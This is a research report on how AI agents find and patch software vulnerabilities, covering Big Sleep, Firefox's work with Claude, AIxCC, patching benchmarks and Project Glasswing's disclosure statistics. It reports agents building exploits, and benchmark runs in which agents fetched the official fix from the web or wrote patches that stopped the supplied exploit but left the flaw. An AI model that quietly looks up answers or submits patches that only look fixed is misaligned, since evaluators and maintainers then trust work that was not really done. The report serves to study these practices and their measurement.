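# Can AI agents autonomously find and fix software vulnerabilities at scale?

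## How AI agents look for vulnerabilities, and what the first discoveries showed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as hand over a private file or run a stranger's code. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of one. Large programs tend to contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers (the people who look after it, often unpaid in open-source projects) do not know about. It becomes a one-day when it is public but some users still run the old code. For decades, people looked for vulnerabilities mainly by reading code closely and by fuzzing, which means running a program on large amounts of generated input to see what makes it crash.

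Language models now help find and fix software vulnerabilities. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code browser, a debugger and a test runner. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, splits up the work and checks the results. In the first half of 2026, these agents helped Mozilla and Google repair hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, so there is little doubt now that they can find real flaws. It is less clear how much of the work people still do and how many of the repairs reach users.

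### From a suspicion to an installed fix

Finding suspicious code is only the first step. Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, usually with a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers it on demand. The next step is triage, which means checking whether the finding is real, new and serious. An outsider reports the flaw to the maintainers, normally under coordinated disclosure, which means telling them privately and giving them a set time, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Some companies pay for such reports through a bug bounty. The maintainers write a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the flaw, and release a new version, which protects users only once they install it. Many flaws also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

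Users can take longer to install a fix than developers take to produce it. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team puts the total time for triage, fixing, testing and release at one to two days, and describes the wait for users to restart the browser as a significant further risk. Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix as soon as it appears there and attack people who do not have it yet. Engineers call the period between a fix's publication and its installation the patch gap. An ordinary change takes weeks to get from the main code to the version most people run, so the team moves fixes for serious flaws straight into the current release.

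How autonomously an agent works depends on who chooses the program and the part of it to search, who checks that a finding is real, and who sends the report. An agent may search without help after a person has carefully chosen where it should look, and a person may then reject half of what it finds.

"At scale" should mean fixing many flaws as well as finding them. Ten thousand unchecked findings would protect nobody and take a long time to review. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. That figure includes bugs found with or without AI, and Google does not say how many users had installed the fixes.

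### Aardvark, step by step

In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent running on its GPT-5 model. *Introducing Aardvark* describes the agent's design stage by stage.

Aardvark first reads a project's whole repository, which holds its code and history, and writes a threat model describing where an attacker could get in, which parts of the system trust which others, and what needs protecting. It then checks each commit, or change to the code, against the rest of the repository and the threat model. When a customer first connects a repository, Aardvark also scans the old commits. If it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then writes a patch, Aardvark scans the patch, and a person reviews the result and decides whether to accept it.

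The customer chooses the target, the agent does the first check, and a person makes the final decision on the repair. At launch, OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories, and that its discoveries in open-source projects had received ten CVEs. The 92% does not measure false alarms, and the launch announcement gives no figure for precision, the share of checked findings that prove to be real flaws.

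OpenAI renamed its Aardvark agent Codex Security in March 2026. In the announcement, it reported that the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It also said that false positives had fallen by more than half, but did not say from what level. OpenAI does not say how many of the findings customers confirmed or fixed.

OpenAI released the command-line tool for Codex Security as open source in July 2026 but kept the scanner restricted, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*. In September it added continuous review of new commits, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the product was still a research preview in autumn 2026, and the agent proposes patches but never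 changes a customer's code by itself.

### Writing better fuzz targets: OSS-Fuzz and OpenSSL

OpenAI deliberately left fuzzing out of Aardvark, whereas Google had started by using language models to improve fuzzing.

A fuzzer cannot test a software library directly. It needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated input to a particular function. Writing these is tedious, and code that no target reaches goes untested. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (Google, 2024) divides the work into five steps: draft a target, repair it until it compiles, run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and work out the cause of any crash, and fix the vulnerability. In August 2023, a language model could do the first two steps for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. By November 2024, it could do the first four, but people still had to fix the vulnerabilities.

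The AI-written targets reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier fuzzing had missed, across 272 projects, and led to 26 new vulnerabilities. That is a small number next to the roughly 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years, but the finds were interesting because fuzzers had already spent hundreds of thousands of hours on these projects. One flaw was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and the fix came out on 16 October. The Hacker News (2024) gives its severity score as 4.3 out of 10, or medium.

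In another project, cJSON, an AI-written fuzz target found a new flaw in a function that already had a human-written target. Running every line of a function once does not test every state the function can be in, so a second target with different settings can still find flaws.

The model writes the fuzz target, and the fuzzer uses it to search for crashes. Because a crash is itself evidence, a badly written target mostly wastes computing time and seldom leads to a false report to a maintainer.

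### Searching for variants: Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, let the model do much more of the search. Its agent had a code browser and a debugger, and it looked for variants, which are flaws similar to ones already fixed. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that the team chose variants because attackers keep succeeding with them and because a known bug gives the model a concrete place to start.

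People did much to narrow the agent's search. The team picked SQLite, a widely used database engine, because competitors in a US government competition had recently found a milder bug there. The team collected recent commits, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change. It told the agent to look for related problems that might still be in the code.

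In the successful run, the agent (using Gemini 1.5 Pro) read a large commit that changed how SQLite plans queries and formed a rather vague theory about what could go wrong. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that was not installed. The agent searched the source code, found a built-in substitute called `generate_series`, and wrote a query around it that crashed the program. It explained the flaw properly only after the crash. SQLite uses the column number −1 to stand for a row's internal ID, and one function did not handle that value. In a normal release build, the function would write to memory just before the start of a small array and corrupt a pointer, which an attacker could probably exploit. The bug was only loosely related to the commit the agent had started from.

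SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day in October 2024, before it had reached any official release. Existing fuzzing had missed it, partly because the OSS-Fuzz setup for SQLite left out the affected extension. The Big Sleep team then ran a suitable fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find the bug. Even so, the team wrote that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

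The later record is stronger. In July 2025 the agent found another SQLite flaw, with a severity score of 7.2 according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). Google Cloud said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were about to use it. Google's threat intelligence staff had supplied part of the lead. Google also published a batch of 20 flaws in popular open-source software that year. According to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, a spokesperson said that the agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, and that a human expert checked them before Google sent the reports. By 2026 the Chrome team was running Big Sleep and a companion tool, CodeMender, on new code every 24 hours. Google says this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users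 in May alone.

### Reading the same code a hundred times: o3 and the Linux kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), by the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan, is the most informative early case because Heelan counted the failures. It is also the simplest. He gave source code to OpenAI's o3 model with no tools, almost no harness and no way to run anything, so o3 was not strictly an agent.

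Heelan had manually found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, while auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. To test whether o3 could find the same flaw, he selected about 3,300 lines of code that included everything needed to understand it. He told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs in that code and ran the same request 100 times.

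| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

On the smaller sample, o3 also reported no bug in 66 runs and produced 28 false alarms, so 8 of the 36 reports that claimed a flaw (22%) were right. The three figures (8, 66 and 28) add up to 102. Heelan does not say why, but a run with more than one report would explain it.

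With 12,000 lines of code, the known flaw almost disappeared from the results, but a new one appeared. Two network connections can share one login session in ksmbd. If one logs off, the kernel frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. This previously unreported flaw became CVE-2025-37899. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, and he had to sort the results himself.

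Heelan also realised from o3's report on the second flaw that his own patch for the first was inadequate. The patch cleared the pointer just after releasing the memory, but another connection could use the pointer between the two operations. o3 had identified this problem in some of its earlier reports and made the same mistake as Heelan in others. He doubted, though, that he would have read through all the false alarms carefully enough to find the better fix.

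### What a single discovery can prove

Finding a new flaw in real software is good evidence that the model did not copy the answer from its training data, but poor evidence of its success rate, because companies publish the runs that worked. Google Project Zero describes one successful search of SQLite without counting the searches that found nothing, and a reader cannot tell from ten CVEs how many reports OpenAI's staff threw away. Heelan did count failed runs, but only for one known flaw, in code he had already audited, and his request named the type of bug. People had often done some of the hardest work before the model started, by choosing a program and a part of it where a flaw was likely.

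Even so, the cases swayed people who had reason to be sceptical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers' early trials, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, showed some promise but gave too many false positives to be practical. ITPro was also sceptical when Big Sleep found its first SQLite bug in 2024, telling readers in its headline not to hold their breath for game-changing tools.

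Heelan says he changed his mind when he read o3's report on the logoff flaw. He had seen hints of potential since GPT-4, but results on real problems had always fallen short. By May 2025 he thought the chance of a correct answer was high enough to be worth an expert's time, even if models never improved again, though he did not think they were about to replace experts. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project and had complained loudly about slop reports (AI-written reports of flaws that do not exist), also changed his view as better reports arrived. The Mozilla engineers considered the harness the deciding factor, because it let a model write and run test cases and discard its wrong guesses before a person saw them.

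### Firefox in 2026

In Firefox, AI agents went from finding single vulnerabilities to finding them in large numbers. Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test for their models, so they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did well, but it might have seen some of them in training, so the researchers asked it to find new ones. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that followed.

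The researchers first aimed Claude at Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code that websites send to the browser. After twenty minutes, it reported a use-after-free vulnerability. Three researchers checked the finding in turn, then filed it with a patch that Claude had written. By then Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla told the researchers to stop checking each one and send everything in bulk. After two weeks, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the researchers had submitted 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Some of the other reports described crashes that were real bugs but not security flaws. Mozilla wrote its own patches. Claude was much less successful at turning the flaws into attacks. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two crude exploits that worked only with some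 of the browser's defences switched off.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. It ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each searching one file on a separate virtual machine. Mozilla told each copy, in effect, that there was a bug in the code and to find it and build a test case. When Mozilla got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations under its Project Glasswing, it could swap the new model into the harness.

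Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One of the bugs was 20 years old. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, required an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows to trigger it.

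These figures need some care because Mozilla rates a flaw high based on what the crash looks like and does not normally build an exploit to test whether an attack would work. Many of the flaws would be useless to an attacker without a second one, because Firefox confines the code that handles web pages to a sandbox. The logs also recorded many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed a few years earlier with a design change. The number of CVEs does not show how many bugs were found either, since Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in that release, including those from Mythos Preview, under three CVE numbers. Mozilla said it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes this remark and adds that no human team could have found so many so fast.

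The campaign also relied on people. Mozilla chose which files and functions to scan, using both human judgement and automated signals. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and others sorted the findings, tested the patches and managed the releases, which the engineers say took "a lot of work and long days".

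## Competitions, benchmarks and experiments on finding and patching

Mozilla's count of repairs can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws are left in Firefox. To measure a success rate, researchers build tests from flaws they already know about, as Heelan did with a single kernel bug, so that they can count failures as well as successes. The main weakness of these tests is that the answers are often public.

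### Exploiting known flaws

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois ran some of the earliest tests of this kind. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 published vulnerabilities in websites, container software and Python packages. They gave a GPT-4 agent a terminal, a web browser and a code interpreter. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Every other model they tested exploited none. GPT-4 could often exploit a flaw that had been described to it, but rarely one it had to find first.

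The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that 15 flaws were a very small test set and that working exploits for many of them were already public. The agent could search the web, so it might have looked up an attack instead of working one out. The paper reports that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which makes memorised exploits less likely but does not rule out a web search. The group also withheld its prompts at OpenAI's request, which made the result hard to check.

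Agents search the web when they have access to it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, with web access, had to repair an old bug in a Go package. Its first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official fix. The agent's patch then passed the tests.

Kang's group then ran harder tests. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a planning agent sent out specialist agents without giving them a description of the flaw, and the agents together exploited 53% of 15 flaws within five attempts. The group's *CVE-Bench* (2025) used a larger sample of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited only 13% of them. Both scores are now out of date because they come from models of 2024 and early 2025. In *BountyBench*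 (2025), a test built on 25 real systems and 40 bug bounties, agents also did better when they had more information about the flaw.

*CyberGym* (2025), which has 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects, shows the change since then most clearly. In its main task, the agent gets a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept that reproduces the flaw. The best systems scored under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

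A high score therefore shows that an agent can understand a described flaw in a large codebase and build an input that reaches it. The agent does not have to discover the flaw or repair it. The flaws are also old, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training. However, the agents in the original study also found 34 zero-days, which they could not have memorised. A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers the whole process from discovery to patch.

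### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA had already tested finding and patching together in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Each of the seven finalist teams had built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that combined language models with fuzzers and other traditional tools. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm whose system came second.

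*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final, though many of its authors also worked on the winning system. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, including curl and Wireshark. Some tasks required searching a whole program, and others only a recent change to it.

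Scores reflected how much work a submission would save a developer. A patch earned three to six points, and an input that proved a flaw earned one or two. Correctly judging whether another tool's alert was real earned up to one point. A team could also gain up to seven points by matching a flaw with its patch and any related alert, or lose up to seven by matching them wrongly. Points fell over time by as much as half, and inaccurate teams received a penalty. Without that penalty, the South Korean and American team Theori would have placed second.

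Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. Some accounts of the final give lower percentages because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with patches for 11, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

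DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but the presentation counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof of a flaw or a verdict on an alert, so $152 is not the price of a repair. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. This is a rough upper figure, because several teams paid to work on the same flaws and the money also covered work on real flaws.

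Kathleen Fisher, speaking for DARPA, called the average patching time of 45 minutes "game changing", and the agency's director said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The teams had run them on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which few open-source projects could match. Chin and colleagues built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, to make the systems easier to run. It joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed system.

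The final ranking is a weak measure of how good each team's methods were at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. The winner, Team Atlanta, kept scoring to the end, while the second- and third-placed systems stalled partway through, probably in part because Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

The real flaws that the teams found are better evidence that their systems can discover flaws than the 86% figure for planted ones, even though there were far fewer of them. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, for the good reason that language models might remember old flaws and their fixes. But a person who plants a flaw has to know how to trigger it, and tends to copy a familiar pattern. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting them.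 Others were deliberately easy to find because the organisers wanted to test patching. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing with no language model, it found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The real flaws left in a well-fuzzed program are, almost by definition, ones that ordinary fuzzing has missed.

### What makes a patch correct

Verifying a patch is harder than proving that a flaw exists, which takes only one successful run of a proof of concept. A patch has to work for every input, so no single run can verify it. It must remove the cause of the flaw, cover every path by which an attacker could reach it, and leave the program's other behaviour unchanged.

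*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch that failed on all three counts. The flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler turns a script into simple instructions, which a virtual machine runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes failed to do this, and the virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have touched. The developers corrected the number, but the agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the place where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines still read their arguments in the old way, so a similar script could still trigger the flaw. If the first argument was a real array, the program passed the new check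 and calculated its answer from the wrong arguments, with no warning.

Agents often patch the place where the program crashes because the crash report points there. Google DeepMind designed its patching agent CodeMender, which the Chrome team runs alongside Big Sleep, to trace a flaw to its source using a debugger and other analysis tools. *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) describes a case in which the crash report showed a memory overflow but the cause was in how the program kept track of XML elements elsewhere. CodeMender then tests its patch with fuzzing and compares the behaviour of the old and new code. A second agent reviews the differences and sends the patch back if it finds that the patch has changed something other than the flaw. In October 2025, people still reviewed every patch before Google sent it to a project.

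By then, Google DeepMind had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some to programs with 4.5 million lines of code. An earlier Google system had fixed only 15% of the fuzzing crashes in its test set, according to Meta (2025). The 72 fixes are good evidence that agents can write patches worth submitting, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of patches that reviewers rejected.

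Controlled tests do give a success rate, but it depends heavily on how strictly the researchers check the patches. Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects. They checked whether each AI-written patch stopped the crash, then whether it passed the tests that the project's developers had added with their own fix. One bug made the PHP language crash on `range(9.9, [])`. A patch that rejects every mixture of types stops the crash, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. PHP's existing tests did not detect this error, but the developers' new test did.

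Shen and colleagues went further for PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks in C and C++. They used fuzzing to generate variants of each exploit, as well as harmless inputs, on which the patched program had to behave exactly like a correctly repaired one. They chose flaws whose cause was not where the program crashed, moved them into newer versions of the code, and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would not work. Memorisation was a reasonable concern, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' own.

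| Test | Agent or model | Stopped the supplied exploit | Also passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |

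Scores in the first column of percentages are close to the maximum, while those in the second are still far below it. Every agent failed on the same 67 PatchBench tasks, and raising the spending limit fivefold barely helped. PatchBench's tasks are harder than average, however, because Shen and colleagues left out flaws whose cause was close to the crash. A developer's test can also reject a safe patch that makes a different design choice from the developer's.

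Faults in the evaluation can also lower a score. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code was calling a second model to check each command. Their system did not recognise that model, so every command waited about two minutes, and slow projects could run out of time. In another case, the agent wrote a correct patch and then added its own test to the file that the developers' test was meant to change. The two edits conflicted, so the scoring program recorded a failure.

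Newer models write better patches. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Its patches for 53 of them passed every automatic check, but two experts reviewed those patches and rejected 20, leaving 33. Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, repeated the test in early 2026, and its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best agents correctly patched about 45.

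### The dispute over the FLAWED study

The most widely reported result on AI patching in 2026 was much worse than any of these. The password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six newly disclosed vulnerabilities in a study called FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who report the study in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, wanted flaws too recent for the models to have seen in training, and chose only those whose official fix needed non-trivial changes across several files, functions or code paths. The six included "Copy Fail" in the Linux kernel and a flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox.

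Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, because the researchers ran every combination of nine prompts and three working arrangements 20 times. The prompts varied in tone, completeness and accuracy, to imitate what a busy developer might type. In one arrangement the model had a single try, in another it could keep trying with the help of a checking tool, and in the third it could explore freely. The attempts produced 6,480 patches, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

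1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a revised account of the study, reports these results:

- 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw completely and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

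With correct guidance, the first figure rose to 31%. With wrong guidance about the cause or the fix, it fell to 15%.

Trail of Bits replied in September 2026 with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, it objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix, that others included instructions not to run tests, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Excluding cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit that came with the task.

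Both figures can be true because they measure different things. If a flaw can be reached by two routes and the supplied exploit uses one of them, a patch that closes only that route counts towards the 86% but fails 1Password's test. So does a patch that stops the attack by refusing a whole class of valid input. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself called the 86% far too generous as a measure of repair. The two percentages come from different sets of patches, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact share of incomplete patches. A gap is unsurprising, though, since the best PatchBench agents stopped 97% of exploits and solved 59% of the tasks.

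The criticism of the prompts is fair, and 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have limited the agents. But wrong guidance does not explain most of the failures, since correct guidance raised the success rate only to 31%. The choice of flaws probably matters more. The six flaws tested were difficult, and results varied a lot between them, so they cannot establish a success rate for patching in general. Much of the coverage left out this limit. For instance, the title of Bressers's (2026) podcast interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, refers to AI patches in general.

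The grading is also a weakness. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and the researchers averaged the grades and passed disagreements to people. This method could have skewed the result in either direction. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as complete fixes, with or without side effects, were fragile. In the Spring AI framework, for example, both models often filtered out dangerous characters but left the unsafe component in place.

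The researchers' stated hypothesis has also changed, from a failure rate above 30% in the original paper to a success rate above 67% on the revised page. The result confirms the original hypothesis but is surprising under the revised one.

Neither side was neutral. Trail of Bits partnered with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which uses OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and promoted the project's early results in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The FLAWED paper criticised two of the project's patches. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper's three authors had all come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Hussain criticised the paper's scholarship, saying it contained arithmetic errors, overlooked earlier research such as Meta's patching benchmark, and used "peer review" to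 mean comments from three people in the industry.

The study also has no human baseline, as flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out. The post is a polemic, but it cites a good example from the paper. The maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced an AI-assisted patch with their own and introduced a new crash. Other tests suggest that this was not an isolated case. The *CyberGym* researchers found 18 old patches that had never fully fixed the flaw, and Shen and colleagues had to discard some official fixes that missed the cause. A fair comparison would give people the same flaws and grade their first attempts by the same rules, which none of these studies did.

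An attempt in the FLAWED study cost between two and three dollars, including the automatic checks but not human review to decide whether to accept the patch. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, for a complex flaw, a reviewer has to understand the code about as well as someone who could have written the fix, and would spend most of their time rejecting bad patches.

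## What happens when AI findings reach real projects

In these tests, researchers had set aside time to check the AI's work. In real projects, the people who have to check it are a company's security staff or an open-source project's maintainers, who may be volunteers with other work to do.

### XBOW and the bug bounties

In June 2025, an AI system built by the security company XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The system attacked live websites, and separate programs called validators tested each finding. For example, to confirm a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, a validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the injected code ran. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required.

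By its own count, XBOW had sent companies about 1,060 vulnerability reports. The companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted some 300 more. They had closed just over 200 reports as duplicates and a similar number as informative, and most of the rest were still awaiting a decision.

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation points, which they earn mainly for valid reports. XBOW's first place shows that many companies accepted its findings, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. But a system that can test hundreds of sites at once will collect points faster than a person who spends a month on one difficult flaw, so the ranking does not show that XBOW was the more skilled hacker. The ranking also leaves out the cost and the searches that found nothing.

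HackerOne later ranked companies separately from individuals. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, lets hackers use AI but does not accept output they have not verified.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Open-source projects receive reports on a much larger scale. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a dashboard of the results. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures, from which the shares follow:

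| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw a model has produced, before anyone checks it. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. They have checked about one candidate in six, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so the 94.2% may not hold for the rest.

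Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Only the other 1,862 had gone through a firm first, so Anthropic had not reported 4,147 of the 6,009 findings that a firm judged valid. Some of those are presumably duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others that are real.

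Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate. The figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will not fix, for instance because attackers could rarely reach the code. Anthropic includes them because the firms can only judge whether a flaw is real, and the maintainers decide later whether to fix it.

The true positive rate depends noticeably on how it is defined. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. The rate would be 99% by the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates, but only 88% of the findings were both real and new enough to report.

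The models also overstate how serious flaws are. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% high or critical.

At that time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most reports were less than 90 days old. By early November, maintainers had patched the flaws in 12.4% of all reports, although that figure includes less serious flaws and many new reports. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The 629 fixes have been released, but Anthropic does not know how many users have installed them.

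### VulnCheck's count of 217

The security company VulnCheck judges the same record much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws and compares them with all 37,966 candidates, a rate of about 0.6%.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, a list of digital fingerprints that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered its findings. The 629 comes from the dashboard and covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a ledger entry does not reveal the project or the CVE until the disclosure window closes, which can be about 45 days after a patch comes out. The dashboard can therefore count a flaw as patched while its ledger entry is still mostly hidden. This probably explains much of the gap, though neither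 organisation says so.

VulnCheck's other work also suggests that 217 is too low. It traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching CVE records, security advisories and Linux commits. A CVE does not prove that a fix exists, but projects often publish the two together. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. However, private reporting is meant to get a fix out before attackers learn of a flaw, so successful disclosure would also mean that few flaws are exploited.

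The repair rate should also be calculated from reports rather than candidates, since maintainers cannot fix vulnerabilities that nobody has reported to them. About one in eight of the 5,087 reports has been patched. That share is still small, and VulnCheck is right that the backlog is growing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

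VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. VulnCheck blames delay, arguing that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But in the ledger, "duplicate" means a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these, so the increase points to poor sorting and extra work for maintainers.

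### Companies that repair their own code

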